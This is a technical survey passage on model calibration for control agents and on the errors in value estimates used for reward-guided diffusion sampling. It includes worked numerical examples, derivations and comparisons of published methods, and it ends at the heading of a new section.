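The reliability curve plots this check by showing, for a series of levels $p$, the share of real outcomes that fell below the model's quantile for that level. A calibrated model's curve follows the diagonal. If a model is overconfident, too many outcomes land in its tails, so the curve runs above the diagonal at low levels and below it at high ones. For predictions about categories, the usual summary is the expected calibration error, which sorts predictions into bins and uses only the most likely category. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]*, warns that the error's value depends on the arbitrary number and width of the bins.

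A calibrated model may still be useless. Simeone gives the example of a predictor that ignores its input and always reports the overall frequency of each outcome. This predictor is perfectly calibrated but lacks sharpness, the tendency to give probabilities close to 0 or 1.

A proper scoring rule measures both calibration and how well forecasts separate likely events from unlikely ones. Under such a rule, a forecaster gets the best score on average by reporting the true probabilities. One example is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. The average Brier score is the sum of a calibration term and a term that falls as that separation improves.

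Suppose two actions succeed 90% and 10% of the time and are equally common in the data. A model with the exact probabilities has an average Brier score of 0.09, all of it due to chance in the outcomes. A model that assigns 50% to both actions is perfectly calibrated on these data and scores 0.25. An overconfident model that assigns 100% and 0% scores 0.10, of which 0.01 is the penalty for miscalibration. Of these two imperfect models, only the overconfident one identifies the better action. Malik and colleagues argue that calibration is much more important than sharpness in a control agent's model. The opposite is true in this example, and they acknowledge that a miscalibrated model can work well if it ranks the actions correctly.

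### What calibration guarantees about a value

The argument for calibration rests on a lemma that Malik and colleagues prove for discrete variables $X$ and $Y$. If a model $Q$ is calibrated, then for any function $G$ of the outcome

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim P(Y)}\left[G(y)\right]=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P(X)}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim Q(Y\mid x)}\left[G(y)\right]$$

This holds because, among inputs where a calibrated model gives an outcome the same probability, the outcome occurs as often as predicted. Averaged over all inputs, the predicted probability therefore equals the outcome's true frequency. With $G$ as the reward, the average predicted reward also equals the average real reward. Their Theorem 1 extends this to whole futures, showing that a policy has the same value under any calibrated model as in the real environment.

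The theorem covers only the value averaged over the states that the policy visits in the long run, and it requires the model to be calibrated on the states and actions that this same policy produces. Under those conditions, the average value equals the average reward per step divided by $1-\gamma$. Anyone who had run the policy for long enough could calculate it from the recorded rewards, without a model. The theorem guarantees nothing about the values of single actions in single states, which a planner compares.

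The model that predicts 50% for both actions, for example, correctly predicts that a policy choosing at random will succeed half the time, but it gives a planner no reason to prefer either action. Once a policy always picks the better action, it succeeds 90% of the time while the model still predicts 50%, so the model is miscalibrated on the new policy's data. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because its condition no longer holds. To compare the two fixed policies, the model would have to be calibrated under each of them, which here means already knowing both success rates. Malik and colleagues' algorithm recalibrates the model after each new round of data (a later section covers how well this works in control agents). It can therefore check calibration as the policy changes, but not for a policy that nobody has run, because there is no data from that policy.

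Ordinary training can produce such a model. Kim and Perdomo (2022), in *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity*, describe a problem with two kinds of people and two possible decisions, where success depends only on whether the decision suits the person. When the problem's free parameter is set to 0.4, a match succeeds 90% of the time and a mismatch 10%. A logistic regression with one term for the person and one for the decision predicts 50% for every combination, even when trained on randomised decisions, because neither factor predicts success on its own. Adding the product of the two as an input fixes this, but the modeller has to know to include it.

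A stricter condition, distribution calibration, requires that among all inputs given the same list of predicted probabilities, the outcomes occur with those probabilities. Simeone gives a proof that acting on such predictions is optimal, on average, among policies that see only the prediction. Suppose that B's good outcome has probability 0.9 on dry days and 0.5 on wet ones, and that the two are equally common. A model that always predicts 0.7 is calibrated, so the agent always takes A and earns 1, which is the best it can do from that prediction. If it knew the weather, it would take B on dry days for an expected 1.4 and average 1.2 overall.

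### Calibration aimed at the decision

Since the same ten-point error can be harmless in one decision and harmful in another, some researchers measure miscalibration by how much payoff it loses. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) defines calibration decision loss as the largest such loss over all decision tasks with payoffs between 0 and 1. A model that predicts 0.80 when the true probability is 0.70 loses nothing in the A-or-B choice, but its calibration decision loss would still be positive, because some other pair of payoffs puts the switching point between 0.70 and 0.80.

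Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, turn this into a requirement that a predictor can meet for a chosen set of tasks. Write $\hat p(X)$ for the prediction, $p^*(X)$ for the true distribution and $\delta$ for a rule that turns predictions into actions. In terms of rewards, a predictor is decision calibrated if

$$\mathbb{E}_X\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat Y\sim\hat p(X)}\left[r(\hat Y,\delta(\hat p(X)))\right]=\mathbb{E}_X\,\mathbb{E}_{Y\sim p^*(X)}\left[r(Y,\delta(\hat p(X)))\right]$$

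for every reward function $r$ in the set and every rule $\delta$ that is optimal for some reward function in the set. *Collaborative Prediction* (2025) puts the idea more simply: the predictions should be unbiased conditional on the action they lead to. Two guarantees follow. The decision-maker can compute in advance the average reward it will really get, and it cannot do better by following a rule designed for a different task in the set.

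For sets that cover all tasks with three or more actions, decision calibration is stricter than Malik and colleagues' definition, which applies to each outcome separately, but less strict than distribution calibration, the special case that covers every possible task. The data needed to verify distribution calibration can grow exponentially with the number of possible outcomes, while decision calibration needs only a polynomial amount for a fixed number of actions.

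Zhao and colleagues tried their method on images of skin lesions with seven possible diagnoses. A hospital that trusted the original network when deciding whom to treat generally suffered a much larger loss than the network predicted. After the correction, the predicted and true losses almost matched, but the decisions improved only slightly over 500 randomly drawn loss functions. The shrunken scores in the previous section also improved forecasts much more than results.

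The definition assumes that the action does not change the outcome, just as a treatment decision does not change the diagnosis. This matters for planning, where actions do change outcomes. A model that always predicts the overall frequencies also satisfies the definition. The definition rules out the 50% model only if the outcome is redefined as a list of what each action would lead to. Then, whichever action the rule selects, the model predicts 50% when the true probability is 90% or 10%.

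Kim and Perdomo deal directly with actions that change the outcome, and they need two conditions. The model must correctly predict the average reward of the rule that it recommends, and also that of every alternative rule $h$ in a comparison set. Write $J$ for real average reward, $\hat J$ for the model's prediction, $\hat h$ for the recommended rule and ε for the permitted error. Then

$$J(\hat h)\;\ge\;\hat J(\hat h)-\varepsilon\;\ge\;\hat J(h)-\varepsilon\;\ge\;J(h)-2\varepsilon$$

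The middle step holds because the model recommends the rule it scores highest. The condition on alternatives is easy to overlook. Suppose a model assigns a 5% chance of success to an action that really succeeds 90% of the time, and correctly assigns 10% to the other action. It recommends the second action, which is worse. That action succeeds 10% of the time, as predicted, so comparing predicted with achieved success doesn't reveal the error.

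The method learns such a model from data in which decisions were assigned at random, and the amount of data it needs grows polynomially with the number of possible decisions. That is manageable for a choice between a few treatments, but a planner that treats each sequence of twenty two-way choices as one decision has about a million possible decisions.

### How predictors lose outcomes

Training by squared error is the oldest cause of these errors. The prediction that minimises average squared error is the mean of the possible outcomes, so if a car may pass an obstacle on either side, the model predicts a path through the middle. Moerland, Broekens and Jonker (2017), in *Learning Multimodal Transition Dynamics for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, point to an earlier video model of the game Ms. Pac-Man. At a corridor junction, where the ghosts pick a direction at random, the predicted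 ghosts blurred and vanished within a few frames. Averaging is harmless if the model predicts the reward itself and the agent wants the expected reward, which for B is the mean payoff of 0.2. An agent that wants B's soft value, 1.64, would be far off if it used 0.2 instead.

Moerland and colleagues tested networks with latent variables, which are random inputs that a network learns to use for choosing between outcomes. On a function with one, two or three possible outputs depending on the input, these networks reproduced the separate branches and gave a single answer where only one existed. However, a network can start ignoring its latent variables early in training, so Moerland and colleagues had to force each variable to carry a minimum amount of information. The study measured only predictions and left planning to later work.

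Some training losses favour concentration on a few outcomes. Maximum likelihood, the standard choice, gives an infinite penalty to a model that assigns zero probability to something that happens. The reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\hat p\,\|\,p)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\hat p}\left[\log\frac{\hat p(y)}{p(y)}\right]$$

averages over the model's own outputs and barely registers what they leave out. Dropping B's bad outcome costs only $-\log 0.7$, or 0.36. A model that can match the true distribution exactly still does best to match it. But one that is too simple, such as a single Gaussian facing two narrow clusters, will settle on one cluster under this loss and spread itself over both under maximum likelihood. The problem can carry over to few-step distillation, which trains a fast generator to produce in one or a few steps what a diffusion model produces in many. Some distillation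 methods minimise an estimate of the reverse divergence, and a distilled generator is a tempting lookahead model because it finishes a half-denoised sample cheaply.

Losses based on value can have the same effect. In MuZero-style training, the model predicts a next state, and the loss is the squared difference between that state's value and the value of the state that actually followed. *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues, 2025) shows that for a model that draws its predictions at random, this loss equals the error in the average value plus the variance of the model's predictions. Training therefore reduces the variance, even when that makes the model less accurate.

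Suppose B's payoffs in the A-or-B example are the values of two next states, and the model can predict only those two. A random draw from the exact model differs from the actual next state 42% of the time, with a squared error of 36 each time, so the average loss is 15.12. A model that always predicts the good state is wrong only 30% of the time, for an average loss of 10.8. Training therefore favors the model that drops the bad outcome and values B at 2. Voelcker and colleagues remove the bias by drawing at least two predictions, estimating their variance and subtracting it from the loss. They call the corrected loss "calibrated", in a sense unrelated to calibrated probabilities. Across 1,000 small random problems, it gave the most accurate values except where the environment was nearly deterministic.

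MuZero avoids this bias because its latent model is deterministic and has no variance to reduce. The model predicts only one next code for each state and action, however many outcomes are possible. Voelcker and colleagues prove that one code can be enough to get the expected value right over a single step. If value varies continuously over a connected space of states, some state is worth exactly the average of the possible outcomes, and the model can predict that state. For B, that state would be worth 0.2. The separate values of +2 and −4 cannot be recovered from its code, so the code cannot be used to compute a soft value or a probability of failure.

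Many of these systems also train the predicted code to match the next code by squared error, which again pulls the prediction towards an average. The value of the mean code is guaranteed to equal the mean value only if value is an affine function of the code (a weighted sum of its entries plus a constant). Suppose the codes −1 and +1 stand for passing an obstacle on the left or right, each worth 1, and 0 stands for hitting it, worth −10. If left and right are equally likely, the mean code is 0, so the model values a safe manoeuvre at −10 instead of 1.

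The remaining cause is gaps in the training data. Moerland and colleagues note that an agent that never visits one corner of a maze cannot learn an accurate model of that corner, and a robot trained mostly on successful demonstrations sees few failures. Even unselected data can miss rare outcomes. An outcome with a probability of 5% has a 36% chance of never appearing in 20 recorded trials. If it is also absent from the test data, the reliability curve can look perfect even though the model has missed that outcome.

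### Planning with the mean or with the whole distribution

Even when a predictor includes every outcome, the planner can discard that information. For a plan $u$ with predicted future $Z$ and cost function $C$, many planners compute the cost of the average future, $C(\mathbb{E}[Z\mid u])$, when they should compute the average cost of the possible futures, $\mathbb{E}[C(Z)\mid u]$. The two can differ whenever $C$ is not affine.

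Huang (2026), in *MDN-VJEPA*, isolated this step in a simulated navigation task. A point robot has to get past an obstacle, and the same action from the same position can take it above or below, with probabilities that depend on the situation. The world model predicts 12-step paths as a mixture of Gaussian distributions, one for each route. Two planners used the same trained model and the same candidate actions. The planner that used only the mean path succeeded 44% of the time and collided in the rest, while the planner that averaged the cost over samples from the whole mixture succeeded 99.75% of the time. The gap comes entirely from how the planners used the prediction, since nothing else differed. In one plotted example, the mean path clears the obstacle, but one of the two real routes runs into it.

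Other predictors in the same task made different errors. A single broad Gaussian put probability in the space between the routes, and the planner using it avoided all collisions by taking paths about 25% longer than necessary. Another model captured both routes but represented them as exact lines, leaving out the small deviations around each, and its planner collided 6% of the time.

The mixture's benefit depends on how distinct the outcomes are. In a simpler prediction test, Huang moved two possible outcomes closer together until they overlapped, and a single Gaussian then did as well as the mixture or slightly better. Both tests suit the mixture because they have a small number of clear branches and the model has enough components to represent them.

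A model can give correct probabilities at every step and still give wrong probabilities for whole futures. In another of Huang's tests, an object could turn up, turn down or go straight. One model predicted a separate mixture for each future frame. Every mixture included all three options, but the model sampled from each one independently, so 99.6% of its sampled paths switched between options at least once. Sampling one option for the whole path removed the switching.

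The effect of ignoring dependence between steps also depends on the objective. Suppose a path earns +1 at both of two steps or −1 at both, with equal probability. A model that draws the two rewards independently still gets the correct expected total of 0, because the expected total is the sum of the expected rewards at each step. But the model's soft value for the total is 0.87, while the correct value is 1.32.

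## Derivations of the value error in reward-guided diffusion

Steering follows the gradient of the soft value, so an estimate that is too high by the same amount everywhere does no harm, but a small error that varies between noisy samples pushes them the wrong way.

### Why exact steering needs the soft value

Take the generator's clean samples, tilt their distribution by $e^{r(z)}$, and add noise as in training. The density of the noisy samples is then

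$$p^r_t(x)=\frac1Z\int p_t(x\mid z)\,p(z)\,e^{r(z)}\,dz=\frac1Z\,p_t(x)\,\mathbb{E}\left[e^{r(z)}\mid x_t=x\right]=\frac1Z\,p_t(x)\,e^{V_t(x)}$$

where $p_t(x)$ is the density of noisy samples from the original generator. The second step is Bayes' rule. A sampler that passes through these noisy distributions in turn ends at the tilted one, and for that it needs the gradient of $\log p^r_t$, which is $\nabla\log p_t+\nabla V_t$. The original model already supplies the first term. Holderrieth and colleagues give the corrected velocity as the original velocity plus $b_t\nabla V_t$. For the common schedule $\alpha_t=t$, $\sigma_t=1-t$, the multiplier $b_t$ is $(1-t)/t$.

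The average inside $V_t$ runs over the posterior, the distribution of all the clean samples that $x$ could still become. Differentiating it gives

$$\nabla V_t(x)=\frac{\alpha_t}{\sigma_t^2}\left(\frac{\mathbb{E}[z\,e^{r(z)}\mid x]}{\mathbb{E}[e^{r(z)}\mid x]}-\mathbb{E}[z\mid x]\right)$$

The bracket is the difference between two averages of the possible clean samples, one weighted by $e^{r}$ and one not. Exact steering shifts the model's prediction from the plain average to the weighted one, which depends on every possible clean sample with a high reward.

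Most practical methods target the simpler expected reward, $\bar V_t(x)=\mathbb{E}[r(z)\mid x]$. Kim (2026) notes in *VaLoP* that when the reward is weak, the soft value equals this expected reward plus half the variance of the reward, plus smaller terms. When the reward is strong, the two gradients can differ greatly. For example, suppose clean samples are +1 or −1, equally often, and the reward is $2z$. At $x=0$, where both values of $z$ are equally likely, the gradient of the soft value is $0.96\,\alpha_t/\sigma_t^2$, while the gradient of the expected reward is $2\,\alpha_t/\sigma_t^2$, about twice as large. Practitioners who use the expected reward usually tune the steering strength by hand, which can offset this kind of error on average but not at every noise level.

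### Scoring the denoised mean

The cheapest estimate feeds the denoiser's output to the reward function:

$$V_t(x)\approx r(D_t(x)),\qquad D_t(x)=\mathbb{E}[z\mid x_t=x]$$

Diffusion posterior sampling, a widely used steering method, follows the gradient of this estimate. The sampler already computes the denoised mean at every step, so the gradient adds only one backward pass through the denoiser and the reward model.

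In the example with endings at +1 and −1, the denoised mean at $x=0$ is 0, which is not a possible ending. If the reward is $z^2$, both endings have reward 1, so the expected reward and the soft value are both 1, but the estimate is 0. If the reward is $-z^2$, both endings have reward −1 and the estimate is still 0, which is too high by 1. The difference between the reward at the mean and the expected reward is called the Jensen gap. The estimate is below the expected reward when the reward curves upwards and above it when the reward curves downwards.

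The slope is also wrong. Every ending has the same reward here, so exact steering would not change the sampling. The denoised mean is $\tanh(\alpha_t x/\sigma_t^2)$, which is 0.46 at $x=0.25$ halfway through sampling, where $\alpha_t=\sigma_t=0.5$. For the reward $-z^2$, the estimated gradient there is −1.45, which pushes the sample towards 0, a value the generator never produces. For $z^2$, the push is equally strong but away from 0. By symmetry, it leaves the two endings equally common, so the error is harmless in this case.

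Replacing the single point with a Gaussian around the denoised mean helps only partly. In *Meta Flow Maps enable scalable reward alignment*, Potaptchik, Saravanan and colleagues (2026) point out that both approximations are biased and often fail when the posterior has several modes. Suppose the reward is −10 for $z$ between −0.5 and 0.5 and 0 elsewhere, and the posterior has mean 0, variance 1 and no probability in the penalised region. A Gaussian with the same mean and variance puts 38% of its probability there, so it gives an expected reward of −3.8 instead of the true value of 0.

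### Value networks trained on other data

A value network learns by regression to predict the reward of a clean sample directly from its noisy version, without using the denoised mean. With enough data and capacity, it converges to the expected reward under the distribution $q$ of its training samples, but steering requires the expected reward under the generator's distribution $p$, which often differs from $q$. For example, StitchVM, the value network that Kim analyses, is trained on dataset images with an empty text prompt and then used to steer a generator given a specific prompt.

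Suppose the reward is 1 for the ending +1 and 0 for −1. The generator produces both endings equally often, but only 10% of the network's training samples are +1. At $x=0$ the network predicts a reward of 0.1, while the expected reward is 0.5. This offset alone would not affect the steering, but the slope of the prediction is also wrong. It is $0.18\,\alpha_t/\sigma_t^2$ instead of $0.5\,\alpha_t/\sigma_t^2$, so the network steers at about a third of the right strength. If the training data had no +1 samples, the prediction would have zero slope and the network would never steer towards +1.

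Training on the generator's own samples removes the mismatch, but two nearly identical noisy samples can still have clean versions with very different rewards. This makes the regression targets noisy, and on average noisier at earlier sampling steps.

### Both errors as covariances

Kim explains the two errors with one lemma. For any distribution of clean samples with finite variance and any reward with finite variance,

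$$\nabla\bar V_t(x)=\frac{\alpha_t}{\sigma_t^2}\,\mathrm{Cov}\left[z,\,r(z)\mid x_t=x\right]$$

The covariance measures how strongly the reward rises or falls with each coordinate of the clean sample, across the samples that $x$ could become. The proof starts from the effect of a small move in $x$ on the posterior:

$$\nabla_x\log p(z\mid x)=\frac{\alpha_t}{\sigma_t^2}\left(z-D_t(x)\right)$$

Moving $x$ in some direction makes the endings that lie further in that direction more likely. Multiplying the relative change in each ending's probability by its reward and averaging over the endings gives the lemma. Applying the lemma to each coordinate of $z$ instead of the reward also shows that the denoiser's Jacobian, the matrix of its derivatives, is $\alpha_t/\sigma_t^2$ times the posterior covariance of $z$.

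The error of the denoised-mean estimate follows directly. Its gradient is the Jacobian times the slope of the reward at the denoised mean, which is what the lemma would give if the reward were the straight line $\bar r$ that touches $r$ at that point. The error is therefore

$$\nabla r(D_t(x))-\nabla\bar V_t(x)=-\frac{\alpha_t}{\sigma_t^2}\,\mathrm{Cov}\left[z,\,r(z)-\bar r(z)\mid x\right]$$

Only the part of the reward that departs from a straight line contributes. For a value network, one applies the lemma under both distributions and subtracts:

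$$\nabla\bar V^{\,q}_t(x)-\nabla\bar V_t(x)=\frac{\alpha_t}{\sigma_t^2}\left(\mathrm{Cov}_q-\mathrm{Cov}_p\right)\left[z,\,r(z)\mid x\right]$$

The factor $\alpha_t/\sigma_t^2$ is small at high noise, but it does not reduce the error in the predicted clean sample. Converting a gradient into a shift of that sample multiplies it by $\sigma_t^2/\alpha_t$, which cancels the factor and leaves the covariance. The covariance tends to be largest when the posterior is widest. Near pure noise, the posterior is almost the generator's whole output distribution. Near the end of sampling, it contains only close variants of one sample, over which a smooth reward is nearly linear and training on either distribution gives nearly the same result.

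High noise is also when the sampler settles the coarse outcome, such as which of two compositions a picture will have. For a noisy version of +1 whose noise term happens to be zero, with $\alpha_t=t$ and $\sigma_t=1-t$, the posterior probability of +1 is 53% at $t=0.2$, 88% at $t=0.5$ and practically 100% at $t=0.8$. Accurate steering after $t=0.8$ can refine the sample but is very unlikely to change its sign.

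For the value network, Kim also bounds the size of the mismatch. Let $p_t$ and $q_t$ be the noisy versions of the two distributions. The average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two posteriors, over the generator's noisy samples, is

$$\Delta_t=\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)-\mathrm{KL}(p_t\,\|\,q_t)$$

$\Delta_t$ is zero for clean samples, never falls as noise increases, and reaches the full $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$ at pure noise. If the reward lies between $-B$ and $B$, the network's average error in expected reward is at most $B\sqrt{2\Delta_t}$. In the example with 10% of +1 samples, shifting the reward to run from −0.5 to 0.5 gives a bound of 0.51 at pure noise, and the actual error is 0.4. The bound requires a finite divergence, so it gives no guarantee if the training data omit an outcome that the generator produces. It also doesn't cover the error in the value's gradient, which Kim acknowledges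 need not shrink steadily as noise falls.

### The lookahead ratio

Since a value network is more accurate at lower noise, VaLoP reads it there. The sampler takes one provisional step from $x$ towards the denoised mean, to a state whose noise level is a fraction ρ of the current one:

$$x'=\rho\,x+(1-\rho)\,D_t(x)$$

It evaluates the network's gradient $g'$ at $x'$ and converts it into a gradient at $x$ by the chain rule, with $J$ as the denoiser's Jacobian:

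$$g=\rho\,g'+(1-\rho)\,J^{\top}g'$$

When the lookahead ratio ρ is 1, there is no provisional step, and the method is ordinary guidance by a value network. When ρ is 0, the guidance becomes the gradient of the reward at the denoised mean, if the network agrees with the reward function on clean samples.

Lowering ρ tightens the bound on the network's mismatch but adds a second error, because the step goes to one state when the real sampling process could have gone to many. This second error is zero at ρ = 1 and equals the full denoised-mean error at ρ = 0. The estimate is exact at ρ = 1 only if the value network is perfect, and at ρ = 0 only if the denoiser is perfect and the reward is linear. In Kim's image experiments, the best ratio was between 0.6 and 0.8.

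An intermediate ratio ρ can give a larger error than either ρ = 0 or ρ = 1. Suppose the endings are again +1 and −1, the reward is $z$, and the network and the denoiser are both perfect. At $\alpha_t=0.2$, $\sigma_t=0.8$ and $x=0$, the correct gradient of the expected reward is 0.31, and both ρ = 1 and ρ = 0 give this value. With ρ = 0.6 the formula gives 1.64, more than five times the correct value. At the lower noise level the expected reward rises steeply around 0, because a small shift in the sample there strongly affects which ending it reaches. The provisional step applies that steep gradient at the current, noisier state, where the same shift has much less effect on the ending. In the image experiments Kim rescales every push to the length of the value network's gradient at the current state, so VaLoP contributes only the direction, which is correct in this example.

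The Jacobian term also affects the gradient's direction. Without it, the gradient at $x'$ doesn't account for how $x'$ changes with $x$. Kim drew 10,000 random eight-dimensional Gaussian problems with linear rewards, for which the exact gradient is available. In every draw, the corrected gradient was at least as well aligned with the exact gradient as the uncorrected one was. The average cosine with the exact gradient was 0.986 for the corrected gradient and 0.932 for the uncorrected one (a cosine of 1 means the same direction).

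### Following one trajectory to its end

A flow map replaces the blurry denoised mean with a finished sample. Without added noise, a diffusion sampler follows a fixed path from each noisy state to a clean endpoint. The flow map $X_{t,1}$ is a network that predicts this endpoint in one or a few evaluations, and the value estimate becomes $r(X_{t,1}(x))$.

In one dimension such paths cannot cross, so every positive $x$ ends at +1 and every negative $x$ at −1. The estimates for the rewards $z^2$ and $-z^2$ are now exact. For the reward $2z$, however, the estimate jumps from −2 to +2 at $x=0$ and is flat everywhere else, so its gradient is zero away from the jump and cannot guide the sampler. The flow map gives a single ending for each $x$, even when both endings are still almost equally likely. As Potaptchik and colleagues observe, a deterministic function of $x$ cannot represent a posterior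 with several possible endings.

Option B from the A-or-B choice shows the same error if its good ending is at +1 and its bad one at −1. At pure noise, $x$ carries no information about the ending, so the soft value is 1.64 for every $x$. The flow map sends the upper 70% of the noise to the good ending and the rest to the bad one, so its value estimate is 2 or −4 depending on the noise draw, which should not yet affect the value.

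There is a setting in which this lookahead is optimal. Sabour, Albergo and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Scaling of Diffusions with Flow Maps*, steer many samples in parallel with the gradient of $t\,r(X_{t,1}(x))$. They prove that steering alone misses the tilted distribution, and they correct for this by giving each sample a weight. With a flow map, the logarithm of the weight is the integral over time of the reward predicted along the way,

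$$A_t=\int_0^t r(X_{s,1}(x_s))\,ds$$

Other lookaheads add terms for how the predicted endpoint drifts along the unsteered path. These terms vanish for a flow map because its predicted endpoint stays the same along that path. For Gaussian data with standard deviation $c$ and a linear reward, Sabour and colleagues prove that the flow map gives the log-weight increments the lowest variance of any linear lookahead. Low variance helps keep the weights from becoming so unequal that a few samples represent all the others.

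"Optimal" refers to those weights and not to the accuracy of the gradient. In the same Gaussian case, the denoised mean already gives the exact gradient of the soft value, because the posterior variance doesn't depend on $x$. Kim shows that the gradient of the flow-map estimate points the same way but is too long by the factor

$$\frac{\sqrt{\alpha_t^2c^2+\sigma_t^2}}{\alpha_t\,c}$$

With $c=1$, this is 1.006 at $t=0.9$, 1.41 at $t=0.5$ and 9.1 at $t=0.1$. A sampler that uses flow-map gradients without the weights therefore applies much too strong guidance early on, unless it scales the guidance down.

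### Averaging sampled endpoints

The lookahead needs randomness to represent several possible endings. A stochastic flow map takes the noisy sample and a fresh draw of noise, and returns one clean sample from the posterior in a single evaluation. Examples are the Posterior Diamond Map of Holderrieth and colleagues and the Meta Flow Map of Potaptchik and colleagues.

Both can start from a pretrained denoiser. Two independent noisy versions of the same clean sample contain the same information about it as one less noisy version, which is a weighted average of the two. A denoiser trained on single inputs can therefore also denoise a pair. Holding one member of the pair fixed at $x_t$, one can run a second denoising process from fresh noise to a sample from the posterior. Distillation compresses that process into one step. With $K$ such samples $z_1,\dots,z_K$ the estimate is

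$$\hat V_t(x)=\log\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}e^{r(z_k)}$$

This estimator is consistent, meaning it approaches the soft value as $K$ grows. For finite $K$ it is too low on average, because the logarithm is concave and an unlucky draw therefore lowers the estimate more than an equally lucky one raises it. With a single sample, the average estimate is the expected reward. The averages for B are as follows.

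| Samples per estimate | Average estimate of B's soft value |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 1.17 |
| 4 | 1.55 |
| 8 | 1.61 |
| No limit | 1.64 |

Estimating the soft value takes many more samples when good endings are rare. In the earlier example, with a 5% chance of a reward of 4 and otherwise 0, the soft value is 1.30. All eight samples miss the good ending 66% of the time, and the eight-sample estimate averages 0.73. Reducing the bias to 0.05 takes about a hundred samples. If distillation has removed that ending from the sampler, the estimate is 0 for any number of samples. The consistency proofs assume that the sampler draws from the true posterior. If it doesn't, the estimator still converges, but to the wrong value. Sabour and colleagues suggest that FLUX.1 Schnell, an image generator distilled with an adversarial method, trades diversity for quality by concentrating on likely modes.

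Holderrieth and colleagues also show how to sample random endpoints from an ordinary flow map, by adding noise to $x_t$ and then jumping to the end. These endpoints do not follow the posterior. In the example with endings at +1 and −1, take $x=0.5$ at $t=0.5$, where +1 has a posterior probability of 88%. Adding noise back to the level of $t=0.25$ and jumping produces +1 only 64% of the time. Holderrieth and colleagues correct this by reweighting the endpoints, partly by how plausibly $x_t$ could be a noisy version of each one. With the full weights and correction terms, the gradient estimate is consistent. But for large images, the extra terms in the weights grow with the number of dimensions and outweigh the reward, so they drop these terms from the weights in those experiments. Their consistency theorem does not cover this simplified version.

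### Steering too hard with few samples

A value estimate that is too low can still have a gradient that is too steep. Dandapanthula and Boffi (2026), in *Are we really tilting?*, derive this from the gradient of $\hat V_t$ for Gaussian data and a quadratic reward. If the generator's output has mean 0 and variance 1, and the reward is $-(z-3)^2$, the tilted distribution has mean 2 and variance 0.33. Steering with one endpoint sample per step instead produces mean 3.23 and variance 0.14, so the average output overshoots even the reward's maximum at 3.

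Smaller sampling steps do not help, because over many steps the randomness of the endpoint draws averages out and the sampler follows the average of the estimated gradient. With one sample, this average is the gradient of the expected reward, which does not account for the spread of the possible endpoints. In this Gaussian case, the exact gradient is the gradient of the expected reward divided by $1+2s_t^2$, where $s_t^2$ is the posterior variance of the clean sample. At the start of sampling $s_t^2$ is 1, so the guidance is three times too strong.

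Steering converges to exact as the number of samples per step grows, but Dandapanthula and Boffi prove that the output with $K$ samples stays within a constant times $\sqrt{\log K}$ of the output with one. Removing a large overshoot therefore takes an exponential number of samples, though the bound does not rule out fixing a small one with a few. To correct the overshoot with less computation, they divide the reward by $1+2s_t^2$ at each step. This is exact for Gaussian data with equal variance in every direction. For images the variance is unknown, so they treat it as a setting to tune.

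Damping cannot make a sampler favour the higher-reward mode when the modes are far apart. Dandapanthula and Boffi consider two equally common Gaussian modes, one centred above 0 and one below, with a reward of 0 for positive samples and $-R$ for negative ones. The tilted distribution puts $1/(1+e^{-R})$ of its probability on the positive side, or 88% for $R=2$. The reward is flat except for the jump at 0, so the gradient of $\hat V_t$ is zero for any finite $K$, and only 50% of the samples are positive. Running the sampler $n$ times and keeping the best result gives a positive sample with probability $1-2^{-n}$, which is 75% for two runs and 94% for four, so this method exceeds the tilted distribution's probability as $n$ grows.

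The failure depends on differentiating the reward. Potaptchik and colleagues give a second estimator that needs only reward values. It replaces the reward-weighted average in the exact formula for $\nabla V_t$ with a weighted average of sampled endpoints:

$$\nabla V_t(x)\approx\frac{\alpha_t}{\sigma_t^2}\left(\frac{\sum_k z_k\,e^{r(z_k)}}{\sum_k e^{r(z_k)}}-D_t(x)\right)$$

Here a jump in the reward does count, as long as the samples include endings on both sides of it.

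Estimators that avoid reward gradients can be less precise. *Reward Score Matching* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compares estimators used to fine-tune diffusion models. Those that differentiate the reward at a denoised mean have low variance but are severely biased at high noise. Others multiply the reward of a finished sample by the random noise added at the current step and average the products. These are unbiased, but their variance grows late in sampling.

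### Exact gradients and the wrong distribution

Even an exact value gradient can lead to the wrong distribution. The theory behind steering starts from a random process that adds fresh noise as it denoises, and it gives more weight to paths with good endings. If the starting noise $x_0$ still influences the ending, this reweighting should also favour some starting points over others. But the sampler always draws its starting noise from the same Gaussian. Dandapanthula and Boffi show that the output then has the density

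$$\tilde p(z)\;\propto\;p(z)\,e^{r(z)}\;\mathbb{E}\left[e^{-V_0(x_0)}\mid z\right]$$

The last factor partly undoes the tilt, since good endings tend to come from starting points with a high soft value. It is constant only if the start and end of the unsteered process are independent, which makes $V_0$ the same for every start. A "memoryless" noise schedule, with noise $\sqrt{2(1-t)/t}$, makes them independent. Because this noise is infinite at $t=0$, the sampler is numerically unstable, so practitioners use weaker noise near the start.

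Let ψ be the squared correlation between start and end. For the Gaussian generator and the reward $-(z-3)^2$, a deterministic sampler guided by the exact gradient for its chosen schedule gives the following results.

| Squared correlation ψ | Mean of the output | Variance of the output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (memoryless, matches the tilt) | 2.0 | 0.33 |
| 0.25 | 1.8 | 0.34 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.38 |
| 1 (no added noise, so no steering) | 0 | 1 |

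The sampler steers too weakly for every ψ above 0, and Dandapanthula and Boffi prove that no such schedule recovers the tilted distribution in the Gaussian case. Estimating the gradient from a few endpoints makes the sampler steer too strongly, which overshoots the mean and shrinks the variance. The two errors partly cancel, so correcting only one can move the output further from the tilted distribution.

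## Small test problems where the right decision is known

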